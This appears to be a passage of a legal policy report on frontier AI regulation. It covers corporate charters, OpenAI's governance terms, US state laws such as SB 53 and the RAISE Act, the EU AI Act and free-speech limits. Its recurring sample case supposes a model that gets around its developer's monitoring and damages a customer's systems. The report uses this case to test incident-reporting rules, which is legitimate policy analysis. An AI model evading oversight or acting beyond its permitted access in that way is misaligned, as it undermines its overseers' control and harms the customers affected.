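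Another difficulty is that Hawaii's lawmakers and Montana's drafters covered small associations as well as large companies. Owen Yeates, a lawyer for the Grassroot Institute, argues that people use corporations and associations to exercise their own rights. Reason notes that under Hawaii's law, neighbours could not pool money through a nonprofit to campaign on a ballot measure, although each could spend the same amount alone. This objection is stronger for small associations than for a company with a million shareholders who have never discussed politics with one another.

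A defeat for Montana would have little effect on ordinary safety rules, because legislatures could still regulate what companies do. It would confirm that a charter cannot make an otherwise unconstitutional rule valid, and other rules don't need a charter to be valid. Duty 5 would significantly affect whether a rule is constitutional only if Montana won.

### Companies can choose whose corporate law applies

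Even if the courts accept Moore's theory, a US state would struggle in practice to regulate through charters, because most of the companies it wants to regulate are chartered elsewhere.

Under the internal affairs doctrine, relations among a corporation's directors, officers and shareholders follow the law of the place where it is incorporated. This gives the company a single rule on questions such as how many votes elect a director. If every US state where it had customers could set its own rule, the company might have to hold the same election under fifty different rules. The doctrine does not cover dealings with outsiders, so a Delaware company that pollutes a river in California is subject to California law.

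About two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are incorporated in Delaware, although few have their headquarters there. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, are also incorporated in Delaware. If California's legislature wrote Duty 5 into the charters of California corporations, the duty would therefore not apply to two of the developers the legislature most wanted to cover.

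Section 2115 of California's Corporations Code requires certain companies incorporated elsewhere to follow some of the state's corporate law if they do most of their business in California and have mostly Californian shareholders. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), a shareholder relied on that section to demand a separate vote on the merger of a Delaware company. The Delaware Supreme Court refused, holding that only Delaware law determined who could vote. A Californian court might rule differently, so a company facing such a dispute has good reason to get to a Delaware court first.

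Delaware could change the charters of the companies it created, since it has reserved the power to do so, but those companies can leave. Tesla's shareholders voted in June 2024 to move the company's legal home to Texas, months after a Delaware judge had struck down Elon Musk's pay package. The move required board approval, a shareholder vote and some filings, but Tesla didn't have to relocate a factory. The following year Delaware's legislature made it easier for controlling shareholders to protect their deals from lawsuits, in part to stop other companies from leaving. Delaware collects well over a billion dollars a year in corporate franchise taxes, so its legislators would hesitate to impose safety terms that Texas or Nevada did not.

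Congress could stop large developers from playing one US state against another by requiring them all to hold a federal charter. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a similar requirement in 2018 for all American companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, but Congress did not pass her bill. However, Congress would probably have to rely on its power over interstate commerce to require the charter, and it could use the same power to impose Duties 1 to 4 directly.

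### Conditions on companies from elsewhere

A US state also has some power over companies formed elsewhere. Before such a company opens an office or starts regular local business, it normally has to register, pay a fee and name someone who can receive legal papers. California could make Duties 1 to 4 a condition of registration. As with a charter term, the company would accept the duties in return for a legal status. But they would bind it only as a condition of doing business in California, whereas a charter term becomes part of the company's own constitution and applies wherever it operates.

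The Supreme Court has allowed some demanding conditions of this sort. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), a former railway mechanic from Virginia sued his employer in Pennsylvania over illnesses he blamed on work in Ohio and Virginia. Pennsylvania treats a company's registration to do business there as consent to be sued in its courts over any claim, wherever it arose. The company argued that this violated its right to due process, but lost five to four.

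Arkansas used to cancel an outside company's licence if the company took a lawsuit to federal court. In *Terral v. Burke Construction Co.* (1922), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a US state could not make a company give up a constitutional right by threatening to exclude it. This rule applies the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, which therefore limits the conditions a state can attach to registration, as it does for charters.

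Another drawback for AI is that a developer can sell access to a model over the internet without an office in the US state concerned, so it may be unclear whether the developer must register. A statute that applies to any large developer offering its model to the state's residents avoids that question. Both the statute and the registration condition would still have to satisfy the limits on US state laws that affect interstate trade.

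### What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

OpenAI already has safety terms in its corporate structure because public officials insisted on them. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation and stated in its charter that it was not organised for anyone's private gain. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit, and in December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business.

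The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to OpenAI's restructuring because OpenAI was a charity. A charity's assets must stay dedicated to its purpose. Because a charity has no shareholders who can sue if the directors give those assets away, the law makes the attorney general the public's representative. Delaware had authority because the nonprofit was incorporated there, and California because OpenAI operated and held charitable assets there. After months of talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

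The terms appear in two documents. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection that was conditional on the commitments it listed, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the right to appoint and remove the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group. The foundation held about 26% of the company's shares when the deal closed.

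On safety, the attorneys general obtained these terms.

- When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. They may not weigh the shareholders' financial interests against it.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and oversees the company's safety practices. It can require changes and can stop the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
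- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

These are serious concessions. An ordinary board that delayed a profitable model for safety reasons might have to explain the decision to angry shareholders, but OpenAI's directors can answer that their charter forbids them to consider the lost profit. The committee's power to stop a release also goes further than anything in Duties 1 to 3.

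But the terms mostly settle who decides and what they may consider, and they set no danger level at which the committee must act. If an OpenAI model got around its monitoring and damaged a customer's systems, as the developer's model did in the sample statute, the committee could halt it or could look at the evidence and let the release go ahead. The October terms set no 72-hour deadline for telling the government and require no outside audit. The foundation's and the company's boards also had most of their members in common. Jennings required that within a year at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, stay off the company's board, which still allows a large overlap.

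The episode is also hard to repeat. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI's founders had chosen to start a charity and then wanted to move its assets into a more conventional business. Google and Meta started as ordinary businesses, so an attorney general would have no charitable assets to protect and would need a statute to impose the same terms on them.

### Structures that companies choose for themselves

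OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are business corporations whose charters name a public purpose. Delaware's statute requires their directors to balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. An ordinary board may worry that shareholders will sue if it gives up profit, and the public benefit form gives directors some legal protection against such suits.

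Regulating through corporate law gives outsiders very little protection. The board's duty is to balance competing interests, so a board that considers a danger and decides to accept it has probably complied. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares, with a lower threshold for large listed companies. A hospital whose network a model attacks cannot sue to enforce it. The company must report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter requires that.

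A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI registered as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024. In Delaware, a company can now do this with a majority vote of shareholders, unless its charter requires more.

In 2023, Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the normal shareholder structure. As the company described it, five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic would hold a special class of shares that let them choose a growing part of the board, and eventually a majority, so that these directors would not owe their seats to investors. But Anthropic also included a failsafe under which a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. There is a reasonable argument for the failsafe, because trustees can be foolish or captured and somebody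 needs a way to correct them, but it also lets investors remove the restraint if enough of them agree.

Critics of these arrangements argue that commercial pressure overwhelms them when they are most needed, and usually cite OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's board had undisputed legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Many of the employees held shares that they expected to sell soon at a high price. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

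The case is less clear-cut than critics sometimes suggest, because the directors gave almost no public explanation and did not claim to be stopping a particular dangerous release. Staff might have supported the board if it had published good evidence that a release was dangerous. Still, a board needs employees who will work for it and investors who will supply more computing power, and a charter cannot provide either. The 2025 terms put OpenAI's safety committee in a stronger legal position than the old arrangements did, but they do not remove this problem.

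A statute makes it easier for a board to be careful. If Duty 4 applies to every large developer, directors who wait for a licence do not have to persuade their staff to accept a delay that a competitor could avoid. A company's own structure can make its board more willing to accept a delay, but it cannot impose the same delay on other developers.

### The verdict on Duty 5

Some versions of Duty 5 are lawful, but it adds too little to justify the trouble. Delaware could probably impose it on Delaware corporations under its reserved power if the duties it incorporates are constitutional, but the developers could then reincorporate elsewhere. California could not write it into a Delaware charter. Congress could attach it to a federal charter, but the same power would let Congress impose the other four duties without a charter.

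Regulating through corporate law is attractive mainly for its remedies. A charter term gives shareholders a ground for suing directors who ignore safety duties, and a legislature could follow Montana and take away limited liability from a company that breaks them. Victims could then collect from shareholders if the developer's assets ran out. But that penalty would be far out of proportion to most breaches. If the engineers in the sample case filed their incident report a few hours late, people with a few shares in a pension account could become liable for the company's debts. Prosecutors would rarely seek such a penalty, and developers would know that. A legislature that wants victims paid can require insurance, or make parent companies and large investors liable for defined harms, without changing the charter.

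A legislature drafting the sample statute should therefore delete Duty 5 and impose Duties 1 to 4 directly on anyone who develops a frontier model, regardless of the developer's legal form or place of incorporation.

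## Using the general power to regulate business

Most business regulation does not depend on corporate charters. A restaurant must keep its meat cold whether its owner is a corporation, a partnership or a single cook, because spoiled meat makes customers ill in all three cases.

The three US state laws on frontier developers (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) apply to any "person" who trains a large enough model. New York's definition of a person includes individuals, partnerships and trusts.

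### What US courts ask of an economic rule

The police power is older than the US Constitution, which left it with the states. Legislatures use it to write fire codes, license doctors and ban the sale of contaminated food. Cities have only as much of it as their state grants them. California and Illinois have reserved frontier AI safety regulation for themselves, so San Francisco and Chicago cannot add their own rules.

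A business that objects to such a rule usually argues that it violates due process. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids US states to take away anyone's liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fifth Amendment places the same limit on the federal government. For about forty years, the Supreme Court took "liberty" to include the freedom to make contracts, and struck down many economic rules on that basis. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), it struck down, 5–4, a law that limited bakery workers to ten hours a day. Under that reading of "liberty", an AI developer could have made a decent case that a compulsory audit interfered with its freedom to run its business.

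*Nebbia v. New York* (1934) removed most of that argument's legal force. Milk prices had collapsed during the Depression, and a New York state board had fixed the retail price at nine cents a quart. Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, was convicted after selling two quarts of milk and a five-cent loaf of bread for 18 cents, in effect giving the bread away. He argued that the government could control prices only in a few special trades, such as railways and grain elevators. The Supreme Court rejected that limit by five votes to four. Justice Owen Roberts wrote that due process requires only that a law not be "unreasonable, arbitrary or capricious" and that its methods have a real connection to its goal.

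The Court went further in *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955). Oklahoma had forbidden opticians to fit lenses without a prescription from an eye doctor or optometrist, so they could no longer copy a customer's broken lens just by measuring the pieces. Justice William Douglas admitted that this might be "a needless, wasteful requirement in many cases", but he held that weighing the advantages and disadvantages was the legislature's job. The Court upheld the law because legislators might have had a sensible reason for it, such as wanting people to have their eyes checked more often, and did not ask whether that was the real reason.

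Rational basis review suits AI legislation well because much of the evidence about catastrophic risk is uncertain. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a case about cable television, the US Supreme Court held that a legislature may act on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A legislature may therefore require safety tests before any AI model has caused a death.

A legislature also doesn't have to draw perfect lines between the companies it regulates and those it exempts. A developer with $600 million in revenue might complain that a rival with $400 million has trained an equally capable model and escapes the heavier duties. The opticians in *Lee Optical* made a similar complaint about Oklahoma's exemption for shops that sold ready-made glasses. They lost because a legislature may address a problem one part at a time. The $500 million threshold spares small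 companies the cost of compliance, and a court would accept that as a sufficient reason for it.

Laws can fail this test. Louisiana once allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets, and its funeral board tried to stop a monastery from selling plain wooden ones. In *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), a federal appeals court ruled for the monks because it found no rational connection between the restriction and health or consumer protection, and it did not accept shielding funeral directors from competition as a legitimate aim in itself. Another appeals court had upheld a similar Oklahoma law in 2004, so courts have not settled whether protecting an industry from competition is enough to justify a law. This matters for AI because established developers might welcome rules that keep newcomers out. But a safety law would have to be very badly designed for a judge to find no plausible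 safety reason for it.

### Congress and interstate commerce

Congress has broad power over interstate commerce. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court upheld a penalty against an Ohio farmer who had grown 239 bushels of wheat more than his federal quota allowed, even though he said he wanted the wheat for his own farm. The Court reasoned that a farmer who uses his own wheat buys less on the market, and that if many farmers did so, the national price would change.

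A frontier developer is a much easier case than the wheat farmer in *Wickard*, because it buys chips from other US states and countries, rents data centres across the country and sells its model to customers everywhere. A company that trained a model and used it only inside its own offices would be a harder case. Congress could probably still regulate it under that precedent, because such models collectively affect the markets for software, research and computing power.

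The commerce power has limits, but a safety law for commercial AI developers falls well within them. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not an economic activity. In the 2012 case on President Obama's health care law, five justices agreed that the commerce power does not let Congress force people into a market by making them buy insurance. Training a commercial AI model is plainly an economic activity, and a safety law does not force anyone to train one.

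Congress therefore has the power to pass a law like the sample statute. LawAI describes a draft federal bill, known as GAAIA, that would impose reporting duties similar to California's and New York's. It would also authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, and put the center in charge of a system of independent auditors. Such a law could also override US state laws, though some states have already passed their own.

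### The three US state laws

California's SB 53 took effect first, in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. Illinois followed in July. Dunne (2026) says the three laws appear to be an "intentionally coordinated set", since Illinois and New York use California's thresholds and much of its wording, and each adds something of its own.

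The table below is based on the text of the laws, taken from AGORA for California, the New York State Senate (2026) for the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* for SB 315.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
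| Who is covered | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds |
| Main duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the government summaries of risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | Same framework and reports; file a statement of ownership and contacts; share the cost of a new oversight office | Same framework and reports; file a statement; share the cost of administration; protect whistleblowers |
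| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement |
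| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the oversight office for the daily penalty | Attorney general; the emergency management agency for the daily penalty |

Few companies meet both thresholds. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* estimates that New York's law applies in practice to a handful of large companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish a basic report with each new model, but the main penalty section in each statute applies only to large developers. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue that hid an incident would break the law but would not be liable for the $1 million fine.

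All three legislatures chose to make companies publish and follow their own safety policies instead of telling them how safe a model must be. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, warns that legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. On this account, SB 53 is partly a way to gather evidence for better laws later. Its success depends on details that California is still working out, such as how specific a safety framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

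The incident rules are narrow and might not cover the sample developer's case. If its Monday discovery counts as a critical safety incident, the developer must report it to New York and Illinois by Thursday and to California by the Tuesday two weeks later. The damage to the customer's systems counts only if it is part of a disaster that meets the 50-casualty or billion-dollar threshold. Getting around the company's monitoring counts only if the model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer, outside a test designed to provoke them, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company's lawyers could argue that the model had merely exploited a software bug. Duty 2 of the sample statute requires reports of "serious incidents", and its drafters would need to decide whether that includes a case like this.

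New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current statement on file. This requirement resembles the licence in Duty 4, but the company has to supply only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, not test results. Neither statute lists a safety ground for refusing the filing. However, New York's new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, has broad authority to make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements.

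Only Illinois requires an audit. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result. It must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, though it may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

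The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, and examines its internal controls. The auditor does not certify that a model is safe, so the sample developer could have promised a weak biological-weapons test, run it properly, and still received a clean audit.

### What the legislatures left out

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024. SB 1047, also written by the state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that needed more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, and would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill also required developers to take reasonable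 care to prevent such harm, and allowed the attorney general to sue those that did not.

For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for a later one.

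Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. These were objections to the policy, not to California's power to pass the bill. Newsom then asked a group of experts for a report, which set out the "trust but verify" approach that Wiener followed in SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) noted that SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Michigan had moved away from SB 1047's provisions on developer liability.

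New York's legislators similarly weakened their own bill after passing it. The version they passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Governor Hochul complained that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the law close to California's and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

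### Enforcement so far

Only California's law is in force, so the record is short and mostly concerns OpenAI. In August 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Around the same time, he said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta*.

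Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The department's summary of the case cites no statute. SB 53 bans certain false statements about safety, but California had laws against misleading the public long before it regulated AI, so a victory for Bonta would not necessarily prove the new law was needed.

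The investigation shows that an attorney general can look into a developer without a specialised AI agency. SB 53 adds written promises and reports against which he can check the company's behaviour.

### How much the fines would hurt

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as a large frontier developer. It is 0.05% for the sample developer, which has $2 billion in revenue, and 0.005%, or about 26 minutes of revenue, for a company with $20 billion. The $3 million maximum for a later violation in New York or Illinois is still only 0.015% of the larger company's revenue.

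The European Union's AI Act allows a fine of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. New York's attorney general would need to prove 201 violations to reach that amount.

These comparisons exaggerate the difference somewhat. The EU figure is a ceiling, and the European Commission has to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. The American figures apply to each violation, and none of the three statutes has a rule for counting violations. If a developer released a model after skipping five tests that its framework required, a court might find one violation or five. A lawsuit also exposes internal documents, which a company about to sell shares to the public may fear more than the fine.

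Still, a $1 million penalty gives a company little financial reason to delay a new model for a week if it expects the model to earn $50 million a day. SB 1047's penalties would have been much harder to treat as a business expense. A legislature that wants fines to deter large developers should tie them to revenue or training costs, while keeping them proportionate to the violation. The Constitution's ban on excessive fines allows penalties well above 0.005% of revenue.

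### The European Union's legal basis

The European Union can legislate only under powers its member countries have given it by treaty, so it has no general police power. For the AI Act, it relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it harmonise national laws so that the internal market works properly. If France required one safety test for AI models and Germany another, a developer would face extra costs each time it entered a new country, which a single European rule would prevent.

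This power is broad, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has enforced its limits. In 1998 the EU banned nearly all tobacco advertising, including on ashtrays and parasols in cafés. Germany challenged the ban, and in 2000 the court annulled it. The judges held that the treaty does not give the EU a general power to regulate the market, and that banning advertisements on café parasols did nothing to help trade between countries. The court later upheld a narrower ban.

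The AI Act has a stronger legal basis because developers offer the same model across all 27 EU countries, and governments were likely to write conflicting rules if the EU did not act. The treaty requires the Commission to aim for a high level of health, safety and consumer protection when it proposes market rules, and the court has accepted laws that serve both trade and safety. This weakens the objection critics might raise that the Act's real purpose is safety, not trade.

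In the EU, companies can also invoke the freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. Unlike American courts since *Nebbia*, European judges treat this freedom as a named right and apply a proportionality test when a law restricts it. They ask whether the law can achieve a legitimate aim, whether a less burdensome law would work as well, and whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit. The law must also leave the core of the right intact.

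In *Sky Österreich* (2013), EU law required a broadcaster with exclusive rights to football matches to let rivals show short clips in their news programmes for no more than the cost of giving them access. The Court of Justice upheld the rule because it served the public's access to information and left the broadcaster free to sell its rights. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), a Belgian court had ordered an internet provider to filter all of its customers' traffic for pirated music, permanently and at its own expense. The Court of Justice held that EU law did not allow such an order, partly because it seriously interfered with the company's freedom to run its business.

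An annual audit or a 72-hour report is much closer to the football clips case than to the music filter case, because it costs money but does not control how the company operates. A licence that took an agency two years to grant would be easier to challenge, since a developer could argue that a shorter review would protect the public equally well. European judges generally give legislators wide discretion in technical fields, so the developer would need good evidence.

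### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models have some exemptions.

The Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, then assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model from theft. The Act imposes these duties directly, whereas the American statutes mostly require a company to follow a framework it has written itself.

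The Act leaves open what counts as adequate testing, so the Commission asked independent experts to draft a Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do not sign must still comply and show it by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

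The safety chapter turns the Act's general language into steps that resemble the sample statute. A signatory writes a safety framework, sends it to the Commission's AI Office, and submits a report on each model's risks when the model goes on the market. The chapter also generally calls for independent outside evaluation. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for certain other serious harms. If the sample developer's model had broken into its customer's systems, the company might have had five days to report it, compared with three in New York.

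Europe combines a voluntary code with a binding law, so the code does not show that Europe relies on promises. The law requires companies to manage the risk but lets them choose how to show that they do. This also makes the rules easier to update, since experts can revise a code faster than 27 governments and a parliament can amend a statute.

The Commission gained its power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and impose the 3% fine. Companies that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply. The EU's courts have yet to settle the limits of the Commission's powers, and a challenge to a fine could take years.

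### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The country's constitution allows the legislature to restrict freedoms by statute when this is necessary for national security, public order or public welfare, as long as the restriction does not destroy the essence of the right. The Act requires developers of models above a computing threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations, to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and set up a system for handling safety incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. Because the maximum fine is only 0.0001% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, compliance depends heavily on companies' willingness to cooperate with regulators.

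China comes closest to Duty 4. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, it needs the regulator's approval before launch, and hundreds of services have gone through the process. The rules do not cover models that a company does not offer to the public in China. They also serve political censorship by requiring AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese courts do not strike down legislation for violating the constitution, so a developer cannot bring the kind of challenge available in Europe or the United States. China's experience shows that a government can run a pre-release approval system for a large AI industry, but it is a poor guide to whether a democracy could do so within constitutional limits.

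### Which of Duties 1 to 4 a government has the power to impose

Congress and the US states can both require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. A legislature could rationally believe that written plans make accidents less likely, which is all *Lee Optical* requires. The main complication at this stage is that trade secrets can count as property, as the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), so a government that forced companies to publish them might owe compensation. California, New York and Illinois avoid most of this problem by letting developers redact trade secrets if they explain the redaction and keep the original for five years. Duty 1 should include the same exception. A duty to publish also compels speech, so it could violate the First Amendment even if it passes the lenient test for economic rules.

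The 72-hour incident report in Duty 2 is the easiest case. Employers must already report workplace deaths to the government, and airlines must report crashes. A legislature may decide that officials need to know quickly when a model has escaped its monitoring, even if most reported incidents turn out to be harmless.

Duty 3 is within the same power, but the Fourth Amendment affects how a legislature should write it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker. A law that sends a private auditor into a company could raise a similar problem. The sample statute should therefore let a developer ask a judge to narrow an unreasonable demand before facing a penalty for refusing it.

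A licence is a heavier burden, but governments have long required them for dangerous activities. The Supreme Court upheld West Virginia's licences for doctors in 1889. A company cannot sell a new drug or operate a nuclear reactor without federal approval, however confident it is in its own tests. Duty 4 therefore passes the basic test, provided that a legislature enacts it. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have expected clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance, so a federal agency could not safely rely on an older, vaguer statute to license AI. The law should also set the criteria and a deadline for the agency's decision, and give a developer that fails reasons and a hearing. Without those protections, officials could block a product indefinitely without explaining why.

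## Checking a law against free speech rights

Judges uphold almost any economic rule that has a sensible purpose, but they examine rules about speech much more closely. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech against both Congress and the US states, and companies can invoke it, as *Citizens United* confirmed. It also protects the right not to speak. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that public schools could not force children to salute the flag and recite the pledge of allegiance. A developer can therefore bring a free speech claim against Duty 1 of the sample statute, even though the duty doesn't stop anyone from speaking.

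### The questions a court asks

A judge starts by asking whether the rule regulates speech or conduct. Rules about conduct often affect speech too. For example, a ban on race discrimination in hiring means that an employer must take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only", but the ban still regulates conduct. Some conduct, such as burning a draft card in protest, carries a message, and courts give it partial protection.

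If the rule regulates speech, the judge asks whether it depends on the speech's content. A limit on loudspeakers after ten at night does not, while a ban on political posters does. A law that makes someone deliver a particular message also counts as content-based, because it changes what that person says.

The next question is whether the speech is commercial. Commercial speech usually means speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction, such as an advertisement. Judges also consider whether the speech refers to a product and whether the speaker has an economic motive, and some have stretched the category to cover product warnings. When a law compels a business to disclose commercial information, the only remaining question is whether the information is purely factual and uncontroversial.

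The answers lead to one of four levels of review.

| Level | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based rules on non-commercial speech, including compelled statements | The rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, so no less restrictive rule would do |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Most rules on commercial speech; rules on speech that ignore its content; expressive conduct | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and restricts or compels no more speech than it needs to |
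| *Zauderer* review | Compelled commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
| Rational basis review | Ordinary rules on conduct | A legislature could have had a sensible reason for the rule |

The level of scrutiny a court applies often decides the case. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) note in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, while most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer* review.

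### Whether training or releasing a model is speech

A developer would gain most from persuading a court that the model itself is expression. Duty 4 would then look like a requirement to get a licence before speaking. Lawyers who make this argument usually begin with computer code.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program. US export rules treated such code as a munition, so he needed a licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for him, holding that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another and that the licensing rule was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules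 before they did.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a judge had ordered a hacker magazine to stop posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Another appeals court accepted that code is speech, but it upheld the order under intermediate scrutiny because the law behind the order was aimed at what the program did when run.

Model weights are closer to the code in *Corley* than to Bernstein's code. A programmer can read source code and learn how the encryption works, but hardly anyone reads billions of weights to learn what the developer thinks. Safety rules also concern what a model can do when it runs.

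*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) gives developers a broader argument. Pharmacies were selling records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, and drug companies used them to plan sales pitches. Vermont barred this use without the doctor's consent but let others, such as researchers, use the records. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3, and Justice Kennedy wrote that creating and sharing information is speech. A developer could argue that a trained model is information too. But Vermont lost largely because its law singled out marketers and their message, whereas a threshold of 10^26 operations applies regardless of a developer's message.

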